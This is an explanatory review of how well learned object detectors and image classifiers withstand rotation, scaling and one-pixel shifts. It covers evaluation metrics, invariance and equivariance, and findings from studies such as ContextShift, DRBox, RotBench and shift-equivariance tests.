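# Robustness of learned visual detectors to rotation and scale shifts

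## What does it mean for a detector to be robust to rotation and scale?

An object detector is a program that locates objects in an image. For each object, it returns a box around it, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) lists autonomous driving, robot vision and video surveillance among the uses of detectors, and dates the field's shift to deep learning to about 2014. Most detectors since then have relied on convolutional neural networks, which learn their internal settings from labelled images.

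In all of these uses, the same kind of object appears at different angles and sizes. When a drone banks, its camera rolls, so objects look rotated in the image. A pedestrian 20 metres away covers many more pixels than one at 100 metres. A detector is robust to rotation and scale if it still finds objects, labels them correctly and places their boxes accurately over a stated range of angles and sizes.

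### From pixels to boxes

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a filter, often a 3×3 grid of weights, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The grid of results is called a feature map. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier layers and so respond to larger and more complex patterns. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce errors in the predicted classes and boxes on the labelled images.

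The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between calculations. A stride of 2 halves the width and height of the map. Detectors commonly repeat this step until the map is 32 times smaller than the image in each direction (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*). Shrinking the map gives each position a larger receptive field, the patch of the image that can influence it. It can also cause aliasing, the distortion that arises when sampling is too coarse for the finest detail in a signal.

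The network then has to turn feature maps into boxes. Many detectors start from a fixed set of candidate boxes, or anchors, at every position of the map. A satellite-image detector by Liu, Pan and Lei (2017), in *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box*, shows the numbers involved. Its input measures 300×300 pixels and its last feature map 38×38, so neighbouring positions lie about 8 pixels apart. The version for vehicles places 12 candidates at each of the 1,444 positions, all of them 25 by 9 pixels and turned in steps of 30 degrees, which makes 17,328 candidates. The version for ships uses five sizes and six angles and reaches 43,320. For each candidate the network outputs a confidence score and a set of corrections to position, size and angle. (Most detectors use upright candidates and have no angle to correct.)

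This geometry limits the sizes the detector can handle. The receptive field is 108 pixels wide, so the network cannot detect a larger target, and it may miss targets that lie less than 8 pixels apart. Liu and his colleagues therefore feed in the same scene at several resolutions. Other designs use several feature maps, predicting small objects from the fine ones and large objects from the coarse ones.

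Two clean-up steps follow. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a chosen value. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *Recent Advances in Object Detection in the Age of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Ogier du Terrail and Jurie, 2019) describes the common version, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

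Detectors differ in how they arrange these steps. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify them and refine their boxes. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD do everything in one pass. Some recent detectors add a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the image to each other. Several of these do not use a fixed grid of candidates.

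### Scoring a detector

Evaluators decide whether a predicted box is correct by comparing it with a box drawn by a human annotator. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100×100 pixels and the predicted one is 25 pixels to the right of the other, they share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. This prediction counts as correct if the required IoU is 0.5 and as wrong if it is 0.75.

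Average precision (AP) extends this to a whole test set. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. The evaluator ranks the predictions by confidence, moves down the list, and records both values after each prediction. AP is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a test set contains two cars and the detector returns three boxes:

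| Confidence | IoU with a car | Precision and recall so far, IoU of at least 0.5 | Precision and recall so far, IoU of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 (first car) | 1.00 and 0.50 | 1.00 and 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (second car) | 0.67 and 1.00 | 0.33 and 0.50 |

At the looser requirement, precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 0.67 over the second half, so AP50 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. At the stricter requirement, the detector never finds the second car, so AP75 is 0.50. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they compute the area under the precision-recall curve. They usually average AP over all classes, and COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95.

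AP depends only on the order of the scores, not their values. If a rotation lowered the score of the third box from 0.6 to 0.2, AP would stay at 0.83, but a deployed system with a threshold of 0.25 would miss the second car. Readers of a robustness result therefore need the number of missed objects at a fixed threshold as well as the AP.

### Invariance and equivariance

Two definitions make "the right output after a rotation" precise. Let x be an image, T a transformation such as a rotation by 90 degrees, and f the model. The model is invariant to T if

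f(Tx) = f(x)

for every image x, which means that the output stays the same. It is equivariant to T if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a matching transformation of the output. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives this definition for rotations, and notes that every invariant representation is also equivariant while the reverse need not hold. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output alone.

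A detector needs invariance for the class and equivariance for the box, which is how Wu and colleagues state the requirement for aerial images. For example, a car in an image of 200×200 pixels might have a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, centred at x = 100, y = 60, counted from the top left corner. If we double the size of the image, the correct box is 80 by 40 pixels, centred at (200, 120). If we instead turn the original image clockwise by 90 degrees, the correct box is 20 wide and 40 high, centred at (140, 100), and a box left in the old position would surround background. In every case the class must remain "car", and the confidence should not fall.

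An upright box cannot turn with its object, so at oblique angles the correct new box depends on the object's shape, which the old box does not record. A ball 40 pixels across has a 40×40 pixel box at every angle. If we turn that box by 45 degrees and draw a new upright box around its corners, the result is about 57×57 pixels, and its IoU with the true box is only 0.5. A perfect detector would fail an AP75 test against such labels. Upright boxes also include a lot of background when a long object is tilted. In an example from Liu and colleagues, background fills about 60% of the upright box around a ship at 45 degrees. They solve this with a rotatable box that has a fifth number for the angle, and data sets of aerial images now often use such boxes.

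### Kinds of rotation and scale change

"Rotation" can refer to different experiments. Rolling the camera turns the whole image, so the object keeps its relation to the road, the horizon and the shadows, whereas turning one object in an upright scene changes that relation. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested the single-object case on COCO photographs by cutting out one object, filling the hole with artificial background, and putting the object back after rotating, shrinking, enlarging or moving it. A drop in accuracy under this procedure can come from the object's new angle or from its mismatch with the surroundings, and the rotation test alone cannot separate the two causes.

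Liu, Pan and Lei had made a related distinction in 2017, with two measures. For robustness to rotated images they turned the test images in steps of 10 degrees, computed AP at each step, and took the standard deviation of these values, which they called STD_AP. For robustness to rotated objects they left the images as they were. They sorted the objects into groups by the angle at which each one happened to lie, computed the average confidence score of each group, and took the standard deviation across groups (STD_AS). They observed that STD_AP leans towards the effect of rotated backgrounds and STD_AS towards that of rotated objects. Lower values mean less variation with angle. The table gives their results, in percent, for two detectors with upright boxes and for their own detector, DRBox:

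| Detector | Ships, STD_AP | Ships, STD_AS | Vehicles, STD_AP | Vehicles, STD_AS | Aeroplanes, STD_AP | Aeroplanes, STD_AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.51 | 13.76 | 7.21 | 7.82 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| SSD | 5.97 | 13.14 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| DRBox | 0.88 | 1.56 | 0.72 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Rotation hardly affected any detector's performance on aeroplanes, plausibly because an aeroplane is about as wide as it is long, so its upright box changes little as it turns, while a ship's changes a great deal. The measures have weaknesses. STD_AS compares different objects at different angles, so it can pick up effects other than rotation, such as a harbour wall that makes all the ships at one angle hard to find. Both measures show only how much performance varies between angles, not how good it is, so a detector that fails equally at all angles would get a perfect score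 of zero.

In-plane rotation also differs from a change of viewpoint. When a car turns a corner, a satellite camera directly above records the same roof at a new angle, which is an in-plane rotation, while a camera on the pavement records a new side of the car. Software can produce the rotated roof from the old image, apart from small interpolation errors, but the old image does not contain the hidden side. The word "rotation" fits flexible objects badly, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest "pose" is the better term for a cat.

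Scale has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a pedestrian is 80 pixels tall in an image 1,000 pixels high. If she walks to twice the distance, she becomes 40 pixels tall, while the image and the buildings beside the camera stay the same size. If we instead halve the image's resolution, she also becomes 40 pixels tall, but everything else shrinks too, so she still fills 8% of the image height. Many detectors resize their input to a fixed size, which would bring her back to 80 pixels but not restore the lost detail. Benchmarks often report a third quantity, accuracy by natural object size. The COCO metrics, as *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists them, give separate AP values for objects below 32² pixels in area, between 32² and 96², and above 96². These values compare different objects, such as a distant cup and a nearby bus, rather than the same object at different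 sizes.

Results also depend on how one combines scores from different angles. Suppose a model is tested on ten images, each at the same ten angles, and fails on each image at exactly one angle, which is different for every image. Its accuracy is 90% on average and also 90% at each angle. Its worst-case accuracy, which scores every image at the angle where the model does worst, is zero. *Learning to Convolve* (2019) plots test error against input angle for classifiers. Such plots show weak angles that an overall average would hide, but each point averages over images, so they would not show that the model in this example fails on every image at some angle. The average is the natural measure if all angles are equally likely and occasional errors are tolerable, but the worst case matters more where a single miss is dangerous.

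### When orientation carries meaning

Full invariance to rotation is sometimes a mistake. The standard example is the digits 6 and 9, which become each other when rotated by 180 degrees. A handwriting recognizer should tolerate some rotation because people write at different slants, but *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) points out that a model invariant to all rotations might be unable to tell the two digits apart. According to *RECON* (2025), fully rotation-equivariant methods have the same problem because they map a 6 and a 9 to equivalent representations. In photographs of house numbers, the two digits usually have the same shape apart from rotation, so the classifier experiments in *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) include versions of the data without either digit to avoid this ambiguity.

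One response is to make a network equivariant to only a limited range of rotations. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) describes classifiers that learn this range from the training data. On one task with handwritten sixes, they became equivariant over half a circle. They consistently beat fully equivariant networks on two sets of ordinary photographs and performed about as well on rotated digits and tissue images, where every orientation is equally natural.

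Road scenes contain similar cases. An arrow that means "turn left" means "turn right" after a half turn. A detector in an approaching vehicle must still report an overturned car as a car, but the car's orientation is evidence of an accident. An upright box does not record this orientation, since a car on its roof and a car on its wheels can have identical boxes. The system would need to output an angle or a separate "overturned" class.

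In these examples, the right answer depends on whether the object or the camera turned. If only the 6 on a house door is turned upside down, it becomes a 9, but if the camera is upside down, the door and the street also appear upside down and the number is still 6. The same holds for the arrow and the car. A detector for a camera that rolls should therefore ignore the roll but still take into account each object's angle relative to its scene, so it has to use the surroundings.

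The useful range of angles also depends on the application. A detector for satellite images has to handle every angle, whereas a camera fixed to a car may roll by only a few degrees. Training data often cover a smaller range than the application needs. Agarwal and colleagues remark in their survey that the main detection data sets, including COCO, do not present rotated images. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. In one example from the survey, a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO reached an AP of 56.1% on cars in the KITTI driving images, compared with 83.7% after training on images more similar to KITTI's.

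## How much accuracy is lost when objects are rotated or resized?

Current detectors lose much of their accuracy on an object turned by 45 degrees or more, less on a shrunken one, and none on an enlarged one. The most detailed evidence comes from a cut-and-paste experiment by Zlotnikov and colleagues, which transforms one object in each COCO photograph. They tested five detectors with the developers' released weights: the older Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, and the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. YOLO26M is a one-stage detector, and Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE use transformers.

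### One transformed object

The experimenters turned objects by 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, shrank or enlarged them in five steps, and moved them by 5 to 40% of the image's width or height. They counted an object as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.25 overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. They applied the same confidence threshold before computing AP, so their AP, unlike standard AP, also falls when a correct box's score drops below 0.25.

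The AP values from all steps were summarised as the relative area under the severity curve (rAUC), which is the area under a plot of AP against the size of the change, divided by the area that the AP on the original photographs would give over the same range. A value of 1 means no loss. Suppose AP is 0.80 on the originals and 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40 at 45, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The area under the curve is 45 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.50 = 108. Unchanged performance would give 225 × 0.80 = 180, so rAUC is 108 / 180 = 0.60. When angles are measured in degrees, as in this example, the result at 180 degrees gets 40% of the weight and the result at 45 degrees gets 10%, because 180 degrees has wide gaps on both sides.

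The table shows averages over the five detectors, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Change | Photographs | rAUC, transformed object | Change in misses, transformed object | rAUC, all objects | Change in misses, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,582 | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.62) | +93.5% (+61.9 to +147.0) | 0.93 | +8.3% |
| Shrinking | 4,952 | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.83) | +106.2% (+41.4 to +168.1) | 0.86 | +21.7% |
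| Enlarging | 1,376 | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.06) | −8.5% (−12.3 to −5.4) | 1.00 | +0.4% |
| Moving | 1,355 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.02) | +16.4% (−0.2 to +40.7) | 0.97 | +3.7% |

The paper's summary table gives the average change in misses after moving an object as −16.4%. The minus sign is a misprint, because the five per-model values average +16.4% and −16.4% is outside the range printed next to it.

Rotation reduced the accuracy of every detector. D-FINE (0.62), YOLO26M (0.61) and RF-DETR (0.56) did slightly better than Deformable DETR (0.53) and Faster R-CNN (0.51), so newer designs have at most reduced the problem.

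The percentage rise in misses depends on how many objects a detector missed to begin with. A detector that goes from 10 misses to 20 shows a 100% rise, while one that goes from 40 to 56 shows only a 40% rise, although it lost more objects. This may be why Deformable DETR has the smallest rise in misses under rotation (62%) but the second-lowest rAUC, and why its total number of predictions fell the most, by 41%.

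It is also hard to say whether rotation or shrinking does more damage. Rotation is far worse by rAUC, but misses rose slightly more under shrinking. The measures disagree partly because AP also counts wrong boxes, which became 6% more common under rotation and 18% less common under shrinking. Another reason is that the two tests used different photographs. For rotation, the experimenters chose only objects that had boxes covering less than a quarter of the image and that stayed inside the frame and clear of other labelled objects at every angle, but they applied no such filter for shrinking.

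Accuracy dropped sharply at 45 and 90 degrees, partly recovered at 180, and dropped again at 270. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that turning an object upside down preserves its coarse structure. A standing person, for instance, remains tall and narrow after a half turn but becomes wide and low after a quarter turn in either direction. The drop at 270 degrees is to be expected, since a quarter turn to the left should be about as hard as one to the right, though they read it as a sign that symmetry does not fully explain the results. The result at 45 degrees may also contain some labelling error if the experimenters drew the new upright box around the corners of the turned old one, a problem that does not arise at the other three angles.

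The effect of rotation almost disappears when all the objects in the image are counted, with rAUC rising from 0.57 to 0.93. This is mostly because the other objects were not rotated and so dilute the effect. The higher figure therefore doesn't show how well detectors handle a rolling camera, which rotates every object at once. For shrinking, rAUC rises only from 0.81 to 0.86, and a single shrunken object should not lower the total that much. The cutting and filling may have disturbed neighbouring objects, since there was no overlap filter to prevent it.

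The experiment rotated every object by at least 45 degrees, so it did not measure how much accuracy is lost when a car-mounted camera rolls by a few degrees.

### Missing boxes or low scores?

Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute most of the misses to what they call prediction suppression, in which the detector produces no usable box for the object, rather than a good box with a low score. Lowering the confidence threshold can recover a low-scoring box, though it also causes more false alarms. It cannot recover a box that the detector never produced.

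To separate the two cases, they counted the objects for which a detector produced a candidate, meaning any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score of at least 0.01. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the change, they compared the highest scores. Shrinking reduced the share of objects with a candidate by 7.7% and the average score by only 1.2%. Among objects smaller than 32×32 pixels, the share with a candidate fell by 12.6%. This fits their explanation well, since a very small object has few pixels from which to form a box.

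Under rotation, candidates fell by 1.6% and scores by 1.4%. The paper's diagnostic rule requires candidates to fall much more than scores, which did not happen here. These declines are also too small to explain the rise in misses. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects before rotation and has candidates for 95, a 93.5% rise in misses means about 19 more missed objects, but a 1.6% fall in candidates removes fewer than two.

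These figures may be consistent if the candidate counts cover every object in the photograph rather than only the transformed one, but it is unclear whether they do. COCO's validation photographs contain about seven labelled objects each, so the true fall in candidates for the rotated object might then be around 10%, which would explain more of the misses. But the fall in scores would be larger by a similar factor, so low confidence would still be part of the cause. When the researchers lowered the threshold almost to zero, many of the missed objects did not return, which supports suppression in general. For rotation in particular, it remains unsettled how many misses come from missing boxes and how many from low scores.

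### Changed appearance or lost context?

The rotation test alone cannot show how much of the loss comes from the mismatch between a turned object and its upright scene, but two other tests in the study give a rough idea. Moving an object involves the same cutting, filling and pasting as rotating it but leaves its appearance unchanged, and this reduced rAUC only to 0.94. The team also pasted upright objects onto photographs of other places. For photographs with a single object, rAUC then lay between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the detector. (Misses rose by 90 to 227%, but detectors probably miss few objects in such simple photographs, which makes the percentages large.)

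Both losses in AP are smaller than the loss from rotation, which suggests that the object's changed appearance causes most of the rotation loss. However, the comparison is indirect because the tests used different photographs. An upside-down chair in an upright room may also conflict with its surroundings more than a chair in the wrong place does.

*Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2023) tested 38 image classifiers on computer-generated objects placed on background photographs, rotating either the object alone or the whole image by the same angle. Most of the weaker networks were more accurate when the background stayed upright, but the best networks, including the Noisy Student networks (trained on 300 million images) and SWAG (trained on 3.6 billion), were more accurate when the background rotated too. The best networks also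 did better with plain grey backgrounds than with natural ones, so the mismatch between a rotated object and an upright background seems to have reduced their accuracy.

Noisy Student was trained on rotated images, which might explain why it did better on them. SWAG's training used only cropping and flipping, so this cannot explain both models' results. If detectors behave like these classifiers, a test that rotates one object could overstate or understate the accuracy lost when the camera rolls, depending on the detector.

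### Rotating or resizing the whole image

Comparable figures for whole images are harder to find. Liu, Pan and Lei rotated whole satellite images, but the detectors they tested date from 2017. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) tested five versions of YOLO, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, on their own photographs of workshop tools, taken by a camera above a robot's work surface. They rotated the test images by six angles from 15 to 345 degrees, shrank them to fit the original frame, and blended the edges into a background. The test therefore combines rotation and scale changes. For example, a 4:3 photograph rotated by 81 degrees has to shrink to about two thirds of its size.

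The detectors scored about 80% AP on the unchanged images (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95), and rotation with scaling was among the changes they handled best. Strong noise and large brightness changes reduced accuracy more. The size of the loss from rotation with scaling appears only in a chart.

This is a much better result than the one on COCO, but the conditions were much easier. The researchers trained these detectors on rotated copies of the images, at angles from 15 to 147 degrees in steps of 33. Three of the six test angles (15, 81 and 147 degrees) were also training angles. The scenes had even lighting and a smooth background, with little context for a detector to depend on. The researchers did not test detectors trained without rotated copies on rotated images, so we can't tell from this study how much the training helped.

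Niżeniec and colleagues left rotation out of their COCO test because, they said, it does not reflect the distortions found in that data set. This is reasonable for everyday photographs, which people usually take upright, but many users train on COCO and then mount the camera on something that tilts. Training often does not cover that case either. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of a detector for apple stems, reports that Ultralytics, the software behind the YOLO versions in this test, sets random rotation to zero degrees by default.

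Tests on aerial images have a similar gap. In *Robustness of YOLO models for object detection in remote sensing images*, Adli, Bujaković and colleagues (2025) trained seven YOLO detectors on DOTA, a large collection of aerial images. They made 40 distorted versions of the test set using noise, blur and two kinds of image compression, at ten levels each, but did not rotate or resize the images. Yet the paper lists arbitrary orientations and large variations in scale among the features that set aerial images apart from everyday photographs.

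Aerial images provide only indirect evidence of how scale affects accuracy. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, compares AP50 on aerial data sets with AP50 on COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of ordinary photographs. It reports a drop of 50% for Cascade R-CNN, a multi-stage detector, on the drone images of VisDrone, and a drop of 30% for Faster R-CNN on TinyPersons, a set of very small human figures. The survey attributes the drops to high altitude and differences between cameras. People in drone images are smaller but are also seen from above, so size alone could explain at most these drops, and probably much less.

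The detection system itself causes part of the change in scale when it shrinks the image to its fixed input size, often 640×640 pixels. A frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of three, so a distant drone 30 pixels across is 10 pixels across when it reaches the network. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, counted how many objects change size class in this step. In one public data set, the number of medium-sized objects fell from 808 to 482. The count does not measure accuracy, but results from shrinking COCO images suggest that many of these objects become harder to find. Because of this resizing, two cameras with different resolutions can also give the same detector objects of different sizes from the same scene.

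The resizing method, which many users never check, can also determine whether a detector works. Niżeniec and colleagues added strong noise to their tool images at full resolution, then shrank them using either bilinear or area interpolation. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice in YOLO software, computes each new pixel from its nearest neighbours in the old image. Area interpolation averages over the whole patch that the new pixel replaces, which smooths out much of the noise. YOLOv8 reached an AP of 29% with bilinear interpolation and 78% with area interpolation. This gap reflects protection against noise rather than sensitivity to scale.

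### Do vision-language models do better?

Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in words. Their training images are far more varied than COCO's, so one might expect them to cope better with rotation. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability, which is telling how far an image has been rotated. They turned 350 photographs by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked models to choose the angle from those four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

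| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The table shows accuracy on the larger part of the set, 300 photographs. GPT-4o recognised upright and upside-down images but could not reliably identify which way a sideways image had turned. Its two sideways scores average 0.44, close to the 0.50 expected from identifying every sideways image as sideways and choosing its direction at random. Stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably distinguish 90 from 270 degrees either. Further training on the task improved the results at 180 degrees, but any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270, and vice versa.

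Human evaluators averaged more than 97% on the smaller part of the set, which has 50 photographs. This comparison somewhat favours people, because Niu and colleagues had removed photographs that at least two of their three evaluators got wrong. However, the gap at 90 and 270 degrees is far too large to be explained by this selection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

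A rotation-invariant model could name every object correctly in all four versions of a photograph and still be unable to identify the angle, so these results do not show that the models fail to recognise rotated objects. Failing to identify the angle matters when a system has to know how far the camera has rolled, as with the house number that could be a 6 or a 9.

*TDBench* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing recognition itself. Its 2,000 questions are about images taken from directly above, where no direction counts as upright. They ask, for example, whether an object is present, how many there are, or where its box should go. The researchers present each image at four angles, adjust the correct answer where necessary, and count a question as solved only if the model is right all four times, so the score is worst-case accuracy over four rotations.

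A model can score low under this rule without being sensitive to rotation. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the angle, it will be right four times in a row on only 41% of the questions. To isolate the effect of rotation, one would also have to ask each question four times about the unrotated image, with the answer options in a new order each time, and compare the two scores.

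### Unusual poses, networks and people

Abbas and Deny also tested changes of viewpoint. They made 27,540 images from 17 three-dimensional models, such as a tank and a cannon, turning each around one of three axes. They tested 38 networks, all of them classifiers. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average compared with images in which the object was within 10 degrees of upright. The loss ranged from 14.5% for the best Noisy Student network to 45.5% for the worst. They had chosen objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so the starting point was favourable.

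In-plane rotation reduced accuracy almost as much as a change of viewpoint for most of the networks. Since an in-plane rotation leaves the same parts of the object visible, this suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar arrangement of parts the network has already learned to recognise.

Accuracy falls further when objects are both rotated and resized. When Abbas and Deny turned objects around all three axes and changed their size, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2%. For most networks, they could predict the accuracy under both changes by multiplying the accuracy under rotation by the accuracy under scaling. For example, 80% under one and 70% under the other gives a prediction of 56% for both. If the rule also holds for detectors, separate tests of rotation and scale would overestimate a detector's accuracy when a drone banks while it climbs.

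Accuracy fell less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested networks on frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, and on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. Accuracy was 5.2% lower on average for the video frames, but four networks trained on very large data sets did nearly as well on them as on the photographs. People rarely turn an object such as a chair upside down to film it, so this test probably contained fewer extreme poses than the artificial one.

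The study's evidence on human vision is weak. Abbas and Deny judged, without testing any people, that a person would not have made some of the best network's errors, such as mistaking a tank turned by 90 degrees for a shield. They acknowledge that some of the images may be ambiguous for everyone, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. They also mention older experiments in which the time people took to recognise everyday objects grew in proportion to the objects' angle from upright. Orientation therefore affects human recognition too, or at least its speed.

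## Can a change of one pixel or a few degrees alter the output?

A change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's output. Researchers have measured this in both classifiers and detectors for one-pixel shifts, but nearly all the evidence for small rotations and size changes comes from classifiers.

### One pixel and a classifier's label

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Such classifiers expect an input of fixed size, usually 224×224 pixels, so every photograph has to be cropped or resized first. The experimenters used this step to make pairs of images that differ by one pixel, in four ways:

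- Crop: they cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to 224×224, then did the same with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
- Black canvas: they shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position on a black 224×224 canvas, then moved it by one pixel.
- Filled canvas: they repeated the black-canvas test but replaced the black area with colours blended from the nearby parts of the photograph.
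- Resizing: they left the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it from 100 to 101 pixels.

The resizing test changes the scale by 1%. A pedestrian 50 metres from a camera produces the same change by walking half a metre towards it.

Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of one-pixel change to every photograph, rather than searching for a harmful change to each one as an attacker would. They judged the two images in each pair to be indistinguishable to a person, but in some tests the classifier's label changed for up to about 30% of the photographs.

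The canvas tests gave the highest rates, but one objection to them is that the networks' training images did not include small photographs on black backgrounds. The crop test avoids this problem by imitating the networks' training, which used random crops resized to the input size. The label still changed for roughly 5 to 14% of the photographs. The rate varied between versions of the same design. For ResNet50, it was 6% in the version supplied with the software library PyTorch and 14% in the version supplied with Keras, another library.

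A label can flip easily when the top two classes are almost tied, so the experimenters also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. In the crop test it changed by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, which is too much for near-ties alone to explain the flips. The rates of label change measure instability rather than lost accuracy, because the network may go from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

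Labels were least stable for photographs unlike those in the training set. For each test photograph, Azulay and Weiss found the ten most similar training images, using the features that ResNet50 computes just before it assigns a label. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label when the similarity was high, but when it was low, the label changed in nearly 30% of cases, even in the crop test. Labels also changed more often when the photograph was smaller on the canvas, from about 10% of cases when it nearly filled the canvas to about 30% when it measured 100 pixels. A classifier that looks stable on typical benchmark photographs may therefore be much less stable on a small object near the edge of the frame. Azulay and Weiss attribute the instability to aliasing inside the network and to training photographs that mostly show objects large and centred.

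### The best and worst shift for a detector

These results do not carry over directly to detectors, which return many boxes and must move each box along with its object. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) devised a test of whether detectors do this. They applied it to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors: RetinaNet, which uses anchors, and CenterNet, which looks for the centre points of objects.

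They placed each of COCO's 5,000 validation photographs on a slightly larger black canvas, so that no part was lost, in four positions: the original one, one pixel to the side, one pixel down, and one pixel in both directions. They then asked how high and how low they could make AP50 by choosing a position for each photograph.

One cannot choose the best position for each photograph separately, because AP ranks the predictions from all photographs in a single list. The harm done by a false alarm in one photograph depends on the scores of correct boxes in the others. Trying every combination of positions would take 4^5000 calculations of AP50, so they used a greedy search:

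1. Start with every photograph in its original position.
2. Put the first photograph in each of its four positions in turn, calculate AP50 for the whole set each time, and keep the position that gives the highest value.
3. Do the same for the second photograph, leaving all the others where they are, and continue to the end of the set.

This takes 20,000 calculations. Further passes through the set changed the difference by less than 1%. To find the lowest AP50, they ran the same search but kept the worst position at each step. A greedy search can miss the true extremes, so the real gaps are at least as large as these:

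| Detector | Ordinary AP50 | Lowest AP50 | Highest AP50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gap is the distance between two extremes and not a fall in average accuracy. The ordinary AP50 lies near the middle, so if every photograph moved by a pixel at random, gains and losses would largely cancel out. Suppose there are 100 objects, of which a detector finds 54 in all four positions, 41 in none, and 5 in only two of the four. It will find about 56 or 57 objects at any one position, but 54 if someone picks the worst position for each photograph and 59 if someone picks the best. The gap of 5 is then the number of objects whose detection depends on a single pixel. (For real detectors this reading is only approximate, since AP also counts false alarms.)

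The score gaps between shifts are as large as the differences researchers use to rank detectors. With the best shifts, RetinaNet matches Faster R-CNN's ordinary score. Shifts can also cause serious individual errors. In one photograph, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in another.

The gap widened when Manfredi and Wang allowed larger shifts. For RetinaNet on 100 photographs, it rose from 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel to 11.5 for up to three pixels and 21.5 for up to fifteen. Part of this increase is due to selection, because the search covered 4 positions at one pixel and 256 at fifteen. On DOTA's aerial images, the one-pixel gaps were between 4.8 and 5.8 points, somewhat smaller than on COCO.

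### Rotations searched over a grid

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated whole images by up to 30 degrees in either direction, as well as shifting them by up to roughly 10% of their size. A person would notice a 30-degree rotation but could still recognise the object easily.

For each image they tried 31 angles, two degrees apart, combined with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. This gives 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet when the experimenters chose the setting in different ways:

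| Choice of rotation and shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 76.0% |
| One at random | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of all 775 | 31.4% |

The fall from 76% to 31% is in worst-case accuracy. If the camera tilted and moved at random within this range, accuracy would be about 63%. Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did, with worst-case accuracy at 45% for rotation alone and 60% for shifts alone. A finer grid that included the same settings could lower these worst-case figures but not raise them.

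Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame, but this lost content cannot be the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to the images so that nothing was cut off, and tested a classifier trained on such images. Its accuracy fell even further, from 74% to 15%.

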